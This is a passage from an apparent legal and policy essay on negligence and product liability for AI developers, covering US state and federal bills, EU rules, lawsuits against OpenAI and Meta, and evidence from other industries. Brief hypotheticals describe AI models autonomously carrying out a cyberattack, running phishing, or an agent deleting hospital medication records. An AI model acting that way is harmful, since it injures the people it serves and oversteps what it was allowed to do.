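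In the earlier example, the developer that saved $20 million by skipping four weeks of testing was careless under the Hand formula. If the $5 billion accident was a cyberattack that the model carried out on its own, and the developer's protocol had not promised those four weeks, the developer would owe nothing under SB 3444 unless the victims could prove that it had knowingly ignored a serious risk.

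The best argument for such a shield is that no insurer would cover losses on this scale and no company could plan for them. A developer might accept public scrutiny of its safety work in exchange for knowing that one accident would not destroy it. But SB 3444 required the protocol to give only a high-level summary of matters such as testing and security, and nobody had to check whether the testing was adequate. SB 1047 would have made the quality of the protocol one consideration among several, while SB 3444 made having a protocol almost a complete defence.

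The threshold was also backwards. If a model's crime seriously injured 99 people and did modest damage, they could all sue for negligence, but if it injured 100, none of them could. Ball suggests the opposite as one possible compromise, giving developers full protection from liability for smaller harms and weaker protection, or none, above a limit such as $500 million. If the problem is that nobody can insure against a catastrophe, the government could help to insure it, as it does for nuclear power, so that victims would still receive some compensation.

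SB 3444 never reached a vote on the Senate floor. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Illinois then enacted SB 315, which preserves existing remedies. That law's narrow safe harbour lets a developer satisfy the state's requirements by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but does not protect the developer from a negligence suit.

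### Products liability by statute

Other bills would make it easier to sue. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill by Alex Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which also wrote the model bill on abnormally dangerous activities, would declare frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. That would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product in states that adopted it. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. They would have to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

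The bill adds to negligence law without abolishing it, and its test for a defective model reintroduces much of the negligence standard. The court must consider whether the developer's testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", and whether its security and safeguards were reasonable. A careful developer would therefore have a good chance of winning. But following the state of the art, a regulation or a voluntary standard would not be enough by itself, which is the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* in statutory form. The bill defines a frontier model broadly, covering a general-purpose model that could cause severe psychological harm if it ran without human control. Unlike the laws on catastrophic risk, the bill would probably apply to a chatbot that drove one person to suicide.

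The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would take a similar approach nationally. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Some claims would depend on the developer's failure to take reasonable care in design or warnings, while another would apply to unreasonably dangerous systems no matter how careful the developer was.

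The European Union has gone beyond proposals and adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, the court presumes the defect. The second presumption is close to the malfunction doctrine Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt. The directive exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

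A manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is stricter than the one in negligence, where a court asks what a reasonable developer would have found. The defence depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, whether or not the company had it. The relevant period also extends for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. For example, nobody could have discovered before release that the hospital agent would delete medication records when it encountered a new scheduling agent, but a company that kept running and updating the agent could not use the defence once the fault became discoverable. Member states may choose not to allow the defence.

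The EU has no matching rule for negligence. The European Commission proposed one for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

California has made a smaller change that applies to both negligence and products claims. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still offer evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore does little about the phishing agent in Weil's example, because the developer would argue that nobody could have predicted the crime or identified a precaution against it. Choi already thought the autonomy defence unpersuasive, because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for it. AB 316 mainly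 saves plaintiffs from having to rebut that defence in every case.

### The attorneys general's suits

The eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in their own state's courts. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), they allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a safe product although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

Consumer-protection statutes generally forbid deceptive and unfair business practices. A state can prove deception by showing that what a company told the public did not match the facts, without proving what a reasonable developer would have done. A company that tested as thoroughly as anyone in the industry could still lose if it exaggerated the results. A careless company that admitted it had barely tested its model might have a good defense to a deception claim, though not to a negligence claim.

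Unfairness is closer to negligence. Under the federal definition, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This resembles the Hand formula, but because the state sues on behalf of the public, it does not have to prove that a particular omitted test caused a particular death. The remedies are mostly penalties and court orders to change the product, so these suits are a poor substitute for negligence claims if the aim is to compensate a family, though they may change a product sooner.

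### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump later signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, a week before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that the order suggests several ways to challenge such laws, including through the Federal Trade Commission.

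An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress. Illinois passed its law despite the order. On December 4, 2026, Taylor and colleagues still described the attorneys general as acting without waiting for federal rules.

The present campaign threatens the negligence suits less than the new statutes, because the suits rest on general law that applies to everyone. The suits would be at greater risk if Congress passed a national AI law that barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on developers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a medical device case, the Supreme Court read that word to include duties under state tort law. Unless Congress expressly preserved state tort claims, a developer could argue that a federal law meant to replace three states' disclosure rules had also abolished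 its ordinary duty of care.

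## What negligence review has done in other fields

Legislatures have capped, replaced or protected ordinary lawsuits in medicine, drug making, nuclear power and other businesses. Economists have used some of those changes to study what the threat of a lawsuit does, usually by comparing people affected by a change with similar people who weren't.

Researchers studying medical malpractice have found changes in doctors' behaviour much more often than changes in patient safety. For example, if doctors in one state order fewer scans after the legislature limits malpractice awards, that is evidence that liability had been leading them to order more. But the extra scans may have been useless, so to show that liability had been protecting patients, a researcher would have to find that more patients came to harm after the limit.

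### Medicine

The medical profession largely sets its own standard of care, and courts learn what it is from expert witnesses. Most doctors carry insurance, and premiums rarely depend on a doctor's own record, so careless doctors seldom pay for their mistakes financially. A lawsuit still takes up their time and can damage their reputation. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, report that 31% of American doctors have faced a malpractice suit, and that more than 70% of those doctors' cases ended without a payment.

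The best evidence that doctors react to the threat of being sued comes from the US military. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue for malpractice if a military doctor treats them on a base, but they can if they are treated at a civilian hospital under contract. Their families can sue over their own care. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference to study the records of nearly 12 million patients from 2003 to 2013.

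Frakes and Gruber compared soldiers treated on and off a base. Because military hospitals may be cheaper for other reasons, they made the same comparison for patients who can sue in both places. Suppose, with invented figures, that care on a base costs 12% less for soldiers and 7% less for their families. The type of hospital would explain the 7%, and the soldiers' inability to sue would explain the other five points. Frakes and Gruber also looked at bases whose hospitals closed, which sent soldiers to civilian hospitals where they could sue. Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing.

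The researchers found no evidence that these patients did worse on deaths, readmissions or other measures. This suggests that much of the extra testing was defensive medicine, meaning care that protects the doctor from a lawsuit more than it helps the patient. But soldiers are younger and fitter than most patients, so a missed test may harm them less often. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, so they have less to gain from ordering tests. The published version of the study, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls its evidence on spending "suggestive".

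*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, published since 1990, on whether liability improves care in ordinary hospitals. Some measured several outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
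| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The review is strong evidence that malpractice liability has not produced large improvements, but weaker evidence that it has produced none. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so a study could find more injuries where there are more lawsuits even if the lawsuits were making doctors more careful. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid this problem, but doctors often don't know their state's law, so they may not notice a change and respond to it.

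One study that did find an effect on safety examined caps on damages for pain and suffering. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, including Texas and Florida, with hospitals in 26 states that did not. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early version for the law site Jotwell, reports that avoidable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps. The rise was gradual, and few of the additional mistakes were serious enough to kill anyone, which may explain why studies that count deaths soon after a reform find no effect. The published paper, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), reaches the same general conclusion.

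Engstrom finds Zabinski and Black's result surprising because the threat of a lawsuit is so weak in medicine. Only about 2% of patients injured by a doctor's negligence sue, and about one in six valid claims brings no payment. The injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many mistakes, and some other change in the five states could have caused the rise. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings about such reforms and concluded that caps generally reduce the amount of care without harming patients. A hospital association paid for their review, though they state that the views are their own. Zabinski and Black's result is therefore a minority finding, but their measure of safety can detect smaller harms.

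*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) is more useful for designing a new standard of care. It distinguishes changing what the law requires from changing the penalty for breaking it, and compares the two to changing a speed limit and changing the fine for speeding. American courts used to judge a doctor by the practice of other doctors in the same area, but about 16 states switched to a national standard during the study period. The switch required doctors to do better where local care had been poor, and arguably allowed them to do worse where it had been good.

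Frakes and Jena estimated that in states that started with poor care, deaths among hospital patients with certain conditions, such as heart attacks, fell by 7.6%, and preventable complications of childbirth fell by about 40%. Care did not clearly get worse in states that started with good care. Caps on damages made almost no difference.

Those are large effects from a small number of states, and some estimates shrank when Frakes and Jena weighted the states differently. The published version, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (2016), concludes more cautiously that quality "may improve" when the law demands better care. Still, the explanation makes sense. If the law requires doctors to do only what most doctors already do, a bigger penalty gives the typical doctor no reason to change. The same would be true of AI developers if courts judged them by their industry's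 custom. Larger awards might make the least careful company catch up with its rivals but would not make those rivals test more.

### Drugs and medical devices

A drug company in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The agency also approves the label. A patient can usually still sue, and the leading case on this is *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

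A physician assistant at a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine, a musician with a migraine, with Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons had to amputate her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned about arteries but did not forbid that method of injection. A jury found Wyeth negligent and awarded Levine more than $7 million. Wyeth argued that a state jury could not find fault with a label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three. Federal rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so Wyeth could have satisfied both the FDA and the jury. The majority added that the FDA has limited resources to monitor thousands of drugs, and that lawsuits uncover dangers it has missed.

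FDA approval sets a minimum for drugs, and juries can require more. But manufacturers of the riskiest medical devices are largely immune from state negligence claims once a device has passed the FDA's full review (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008). Patients harmed by generic drugs also have little chance of winning a claim about the label, because generic manufacturers must copy the brand-name label (*PLIVA v. Mensing*, 2011).

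There is little evidence that lawsuits make products safer. Frakes and Jena cite a 2010 review by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, which found no convincing evidence that fear of liability had improved products beyond what customers and markets already demanded. Polinsky and Shavell also estimated that lawyers and administration cost about a dollar for every dollar that reaches an injured person through the tort system.

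There is better evidence that liability affects which products companies invent. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants after a jaw implant containing DuPont's Teflon failed in many patients around 1990. The implant's manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had only supplied the material. DuPont mostly won, but the cases cost it far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Congress passed a law protecting the suppliers in 1998.

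The withdrawals were a clear and unwelcome effect on behaviour, since most of the companies that withdrew had not been careless. They don't show whether patients were safer, because some of the abandoned implants would have failed as the jaw implant did and others would have helped people. An AI developer that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of other businesses is somewhat like DuPont, although it knows much more than DuPont did about how customers use its product.

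### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets minimum standards for cars but, unlike the FDA, doesn't approve each model before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency can order a recall if it later finds a defect. Under the federal statute, meeting the standards does not exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability, so a jury can find a design careless even if it was legal. There are exceptions, such as *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court barred a claim over a missing airbag because the regulator had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety equipment.

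A private lawsuit can help start a recall, as happened with the General Motors ignition switch. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt's engine cut out while she was driving. Federal officials had already decided against a formal investigation of such cars. Her parents' lawyer hired an engineer, who compared her ignition switch with a newer one and found that General Motors had changed the part without changing the part number. The lawyer then questioned the company's engineer under oath. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014 and paid compensation for 124 deaths.

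The recall is some of the better evidence that lawsuits improve safety, because it took a dangerous part off the road, although the lawsuit came after many of the deaths. But plaintiffs' lawyers work for their clients, and sometimes it suits a client to keep quiet. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that in 1996 several lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed a pattern of Firestone tyre failures on Ford Explorers. They didn't tell the regulator for four years because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their cases. Most of the known deaths happened during those four years.

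Since the 1970s, when several places replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, researchers have studied whether liability makes drivers more careful. If it does, crashes should have increased after the change. Engstrom writes that some studies of New Zealand and Quebec found a marked rise in deaths, while others, using data from American states, found no effect. After nearly a dozen studies, the evidence is mixed. Drivers also have reasons to avoid a crash that an AI company's executives usually don't have, such as the risk of being killed.

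### Vaccines and nuclear power

Congress replaced ordinary lawsuits over childhood vaccines because it feared that nobody would keep making the vaccines. The Supreme Court gave the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Between 1978 and 1981, people filed only nine suits against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, many claiming that the vaccine had caused brain damage, a link that later research did not support. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The last one estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

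Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, an injured child's family must seek compensation from a federal fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, before suing. It does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the family rejects the fund's decision, it can still sue over a manufacturing mistake, but *Bruesewitz* bars it from arguing that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Doctors must report certain injuries to the government, and these reports replace some of the information that lawsuits would have produced.

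After the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, lawsuits became rare and companies kept making vaccines. In the 1990s a new whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one. Manufacturers made this improvement when they were largely safe from lawsuits, but the suits and public alarm of the 1980s may have prompted the research. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, thought the ruling left nobody to make sure that manufacturers kept up with scientific progress. Congress changed the rules for lawsuits, compensation and reporting at once, so comparing the years before and after cannot show how the loss of ordinary liability affected safety.

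Congress capped liability for nuclear power before there was an accident. In the 1950s companies refused to build reactors if one disaster could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each plant to buy as much private insurance as it can get, now $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Operators also need a federal licence and must accept continual inspection, so liability is a small part of the safety system. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap gets money to victims quickly but does not limit how much harm an accident could do.

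The shared payments give every operator a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up an institute through which they inspect and grade each other's plants. They also feared that another accident would lead the government to close all the plants, so it's hard to say how much the liability scheme contributed.

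Japan took the opposite approach and made its nuclear operators strictly liable without any limit, but this did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese nuclear governance before the accident had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. The damage far exceeded what the plant's owner could pay, and the government had to rescue the company. One disaster cannot prove that unlimited liability is useless, but it illustrates how little such liability may add when the worst possible loss is more than the company can pay.

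### Software and cybersecurity

Software companies have mostly escaped negligence suits. Dean Ball gives several reasons in Hyperdimensional. Tort law mainly concerns physical harm, and faulty software usually costs people money or data instead. Customers accept long contracts in which the company disclaims liability. Courts once refused to enforce such disclaimers for physical products but still generally accept them for software. And lawyers have found it hard to say what a reasonable programmer would have done, the same problem that led Choi to consider a malpractice standard for AI.

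This protection has begun to weaken. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast the user was travelling, after two teenagers and a friend died in a car going more than 110 miles per hour. A federal appeals court held that Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post, did not block the suit. This let the parents treat software as a carelessly designed product. The court did not decide whether Snap was liable, so Ball overstates the ruling when he writes that Snap "has been found to have tort liability".

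Companies that lose their customers' data have faced more lawsuits than companies that write the software. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how a 2002 California law, the first of its kind, made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and many of those people sued. By 2015, one study put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it. Insurers began to cover these costs.

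American officials hoped cyber insurers would act as regulators. An insurer can see from past claims which precautions work and charge careful customers less, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly didn't happen. Companies kept quiet about attacks when they could, so insurers had little data, and attackers changed their methods so often that old data soon became useless. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

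Insurers also couldn't tell which companies were careful. Their questionnaires might establish that a company used encryption but not whether it used it properly, so most insurers set prices by revenue and industry. A company that spent $1 million on better security could therefore pay the same premium as a similar company that didn't.

Liability could get in the way of learning from a cyberattack. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff write that the lawyers whom insurers send to manage an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims could use the record in court. They expect the same pattern with AI, where incidents are even harder to observe and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Except for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are public and frequent enough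 to be counted, they would prefer mandatory reporting, testing and audits.

Schwarcz and Wolff's account of the insurance market is persuasive, but it has no comparison group, so nobody knows how bad corporate security would have been if nobody could sue. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone as well as a password, standard in business. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that some insurers require it, but doubt that they can check whether a company has switched it on everywhere. Both views can be right, because insurers can spread a simple precaution that is easy to name but are much worse at judging a complicated system.

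Their evidence also doesn't fully support their conclusion about liability, because the companies that wrote the insecure software rarely had to pay for the damage. The history shows what happened under patchy liability and may not predict what would happen if courts regularly held AI developers responsible for deaths. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) makes the related point that insurance encourages companies to measure and reduce their risks only if they would otherwise be liable. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, are more optimistic and compare AI insurance with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. They have a financial interest, since two founded a company that insures AI and the third advises it.

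Insurers seem to agree with Schwarcz and Wolff that they cannot price these risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. These exclusions could weaken the argument that insurance will blunt the effect of liability, because a company without cover pays for its own mistakes. But they may also leave victims uncompensated if the company cannot pay.

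### Social media

No regulator sets a general standard for social media design in the United States, so jurors have to decide what a reasonable company would have done. Thousands of families, school districts and public bodies are suing Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, claiming that the companies designed their products to be addictive and harmed children's mental health. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court cleared the way for the first trials (Bloomberg Law, *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2025).

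The first plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors to ignore the posts and videos she had seen, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Her lawyers focused instead on features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. They had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness, but not that it was the only cause. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had barely used its short videos.

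In March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, a majority of the jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms and in failing to warn users. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30% (CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*). The trial judge upheld the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)), and YouTube appealed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). No ruling on either appeal had appeared by early December.

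No other jury in the Los Angeles cases has yet decided whether a platform's design was negligent. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled a case due for trial in August, and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta. The next trial was to cover two teenagers. Meta settled with both by October 30, and Snap settled on November 2, two days before opening statements. Settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026). Meta paid the two teenagers a total of $7 million, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. About 9,800 injury cases are still pending, so even settlements of a few million dollars each could add up to tens of billions.

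The clearest changes in behaviour came from cases that were not about negligence. In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general during a trial in California. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the sum as $17.1 billion, while news reports put it at about $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. According to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026), part of the settlement depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limits on daily screen time. A company that makes its product less absorbing may lose users to a rival, and the condition addresses that problem, which a single negligence verdict leaves in place.

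The day before the K.G.M. verdict in Los Angeles, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating state law on child exploitation. Later penalties brought the total to $942 million. The Los Angeles verdict may have made Meta more willing to settle with the states, but no public evidence shows how much. It is too early to know whether the promised changes will make teenagers healthier. Meta says it had been building safety tools for more than a decade. It also has reason not to describe a new feature as a response to a verdict, because it hopes to win thousands of other cases.

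### Which features AI development shares

| Field | Who sets the standard | Evidence of changed behaviour | Evidence of improved safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Mostly the profession | Strong: less testing where patients cannot sue | Mixed; best where the law demanded better care |
| Drugs and devices | The FDA, with juries able to require more for most drugs | Strong for implants: suppliers left and patents fell | Thin |
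| Cars | Federal minimum standards, then juries | Suits can help to start recalls | Some, because recalls remove defects |
| Vaccines | Federal approval; a fund replaces most suits | Manufacturers left before 1986 and stayed afterwards | Impossible to separate from other reforms |
| Nuclear power | Federal licensing, with capped liability | Operators inspect each other, for several reasons | Impossible to separate from regulation |
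| Software security | Contracts, insurers and some court cases | Modest: more insurance and some basic precautions | Little, and no comparison group |
| Social media | Juries | Settlements and promised changes for teenagers | Too early to tell |

AI development has most in common with software and social media. Developers change their products every few months, most of their mistakes never become public, and no agency approves a model before release. The current suits over chatbots closely resemble the social media cases: the plaintiffs are young, their mental illness may have several causes, and they argue that the product was designed to keep people talking. The chatbot plaintiffs have one advantage, which is that Section 230 is less likely to protect a company when its own model produced the words.

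Like a carmaker, a developer sells the same design to millions of people, so one lawsuit can reveal a fault that affects all of them. The company can also correct a model on its own servers much faster than General Motors could replace a switch. But there is no national database of AI accidents like the records that car regulators keep. AI developers, like nuclear operators, could cause a catastrophe larger than their assets could cover, but they don't have the licences, inspections or insurance pool that nuclear power has. Vaccines are the best comparison for benefits that reach people who don't pay for them, though AI companies show no sign of leaving the market as the vaccine makers did.

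The medical studies are the most careful, but medicine is the field least like AI. A malpractice suit usually concerns one insured doctor's treatment of one patient, under a standard that thousands of colleagues helped to form, whereas a suit against an AI developer concerns a company's decision about a product with hundreds of millions of users and hardly any settled practice for comparison. Frakes and Jena's finding that people improve when the law requires better than their current practice is the most likely to carry over.

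## Whether the prospect of review changes conduct before release

Doctors and carmakers can learn from decades of verdicts. AI developers have almost none, so the claim that lawsuits make them more careful before release is mostly a prediction about how their managers will reason. Suppose managers are deciding how long to test a model. They know that if it hurts people, a jury may one day examine their decision, so they test for longer than they otherwise would. That prediction depends on five premises:

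1. A careless developer expects its victims to sue and win.
2. A careful developer expects to win.
3. The standard of care is clear enough for a developer to follow before anything has gone wrong.
4. The sanction is large enough to matter, and it reaches the people who make the decision.
5. Fear of lawsuits doesn't discourage developers from looking for risks.

A premise can hold for a chatbot's effect on one user and fail for a cyberattack on a power grid.

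### Careless developers expect victims to sue and win

In the earlier example, four more weeks of testing cost $20 million and cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A developer that skips the testing causes $100 million of harm on average, but it pays only if the victims sue and win or settle. If a developer that did the testing would never have to pay for an accident, skipping the testing saves money when the victims have less than a 20% chance of collecting.

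Somebody would certainly sue after a disaster that size, but smaller harms are less likely to lead to lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. They add that lawsuits are harder to bring when victims are numerous or live in different states, and that courts rarely recognise damage to elections or public information as an injury.

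Even victims who know which model hurt them must prove that the omitted care would have prevented their injury. Weil thinks they will often fail, because nobody can trace why a model behaved as it did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would leave a whole class of injured people without a remedy. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a Navy hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a judge or jury may find that the act caused it.

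In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard, because the crew had last seen him more than five hours before noticing he was gone. A search might well have failed, but the court made the shipowner pay in full. Ramakrishnan thinks a plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness can usually expect similar leniency on causation, especially since jurors decide both questions together.

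These rulings help a family that can show what a chatbot wrote and how little its developer tested it, but not the victim of the bank theft, who doesn't know whom to sue. A careless developer therefore has more reason to worry about harm that leaves a record, such as months of conversation with one user, than about fraud or hacking by strangers.

By late 2026, every large AI developer had reason to expect lawsuits. CSIS cites litigation data showing that the cumulative number of American suits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though that count includes copyright claims. In its October 2026 S-1, the filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told prospective investors that people could sue over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

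The threat of lawsuits was much weaker when companies made the decisions that courts are now examining. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months before Sewell Setzer's mother filed the first major suit over a chatbot user's death. Few people expected a lawsuit at the time, so the alleged haste of that release is poor evidence that the prospect of one doesn't change developers' conduct.

### Careful developers expect to win

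A developer compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects to save. If C is the cost, D the damages, p₀ and p₁ the chance of an accident without and with the precaution, and q₀ and q₁ the chance of having to pay for an accident in each case, the precaution pays for itself when

C < D × (p₀q₀ − p₁q₁)

Juries that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones make q₀ and q₁ equal. The developer still has some reason to test, because it will have fewer accidents to pay for, but the reason is weaker. With the figures from the testing example, the results are:

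| Chance a careless developer pays | Chance a careful developer pays | Damages saved by testing | Testing costs | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | $60 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 30% | 0% | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 30% | 30% | $15 million | $20 million | No |

Juries' mistakes therefore matter most when victims seldom collect damages. Hindsight bias, which leads jurors to blame careful defendants, might not stop a developer from testing if it expects to lose most cases anyway. But the bias would give the developer another reason to withhold useful services, because care would no longer protect it from liability.

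Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of winning in court also changes who has influence inside a company. Under negligence law, the general counsel can tell the chief executive that following the best testing practices will give the company some protection if something terrible happens. Under strict liability, the general counsel can't make that argument, so businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk, make more of the decisions. This is plausible if the lawyer recommends more testing, but the lawyer might instead recommend writing less down.

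OpenAI cited its testing and the model's safety scores in its response to the Raines, which shows that it expects evidence of care to count. Its other defences don't depend on care. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and it also blamed his misuse of the chatbot. If jurors accept either argument, OpenAI will win however little testing it did, and other developers will learn nothing about whether testing protects them.

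Most cases settle, so even a careful developer may never get a verdict. Newspapers report the allegations on the day a family files suit, but any jury finding comes years later.

### The standard is clear enough to act on in advance

According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, it is premature to rely on tort law as the main way of regulating AI, because social norms about AI are still forming and nobody fully understands the technology. Large companies have lawyers to guess what phrases such as "unreasonable risk" will mean in court, but small ones may not.

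A vague standard can make a developer more careful than the Hand formula requires. Suppose the developer has done the four weeks of testing, which leaves a 1% chance of the $5 billion accident. Another four weeks would cost $20 million and avoid only $10 million of expected harm, so under the formula the developer can stop. But if there is a 50% chance that jurors would call four weeks too little, stopping exposes it to $25 million of expected damages, assuming that the victims could prove the rest of their case. If another four weeks would protect the developer from liability, it would do better to spend the $20 million, as it would at any chance above 40%.

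An uncertain standard can thus produce more testing than the public needs, but only when the developer knows which tests to expand. If nobody knows which test would reveal a dangerous ability, more spending may produce only more paperwork. The AI Frontiers commentary warns that state AI laws will have this effect, which it calls "accountability theatre".

In some suits, families have avoided the problem by pointing to precautions the company already takes for another purpose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI uses technology that blocks users who ask for copyrighted material. The Raines complain that the company didn't use the same technology to block conversations about self-harm.

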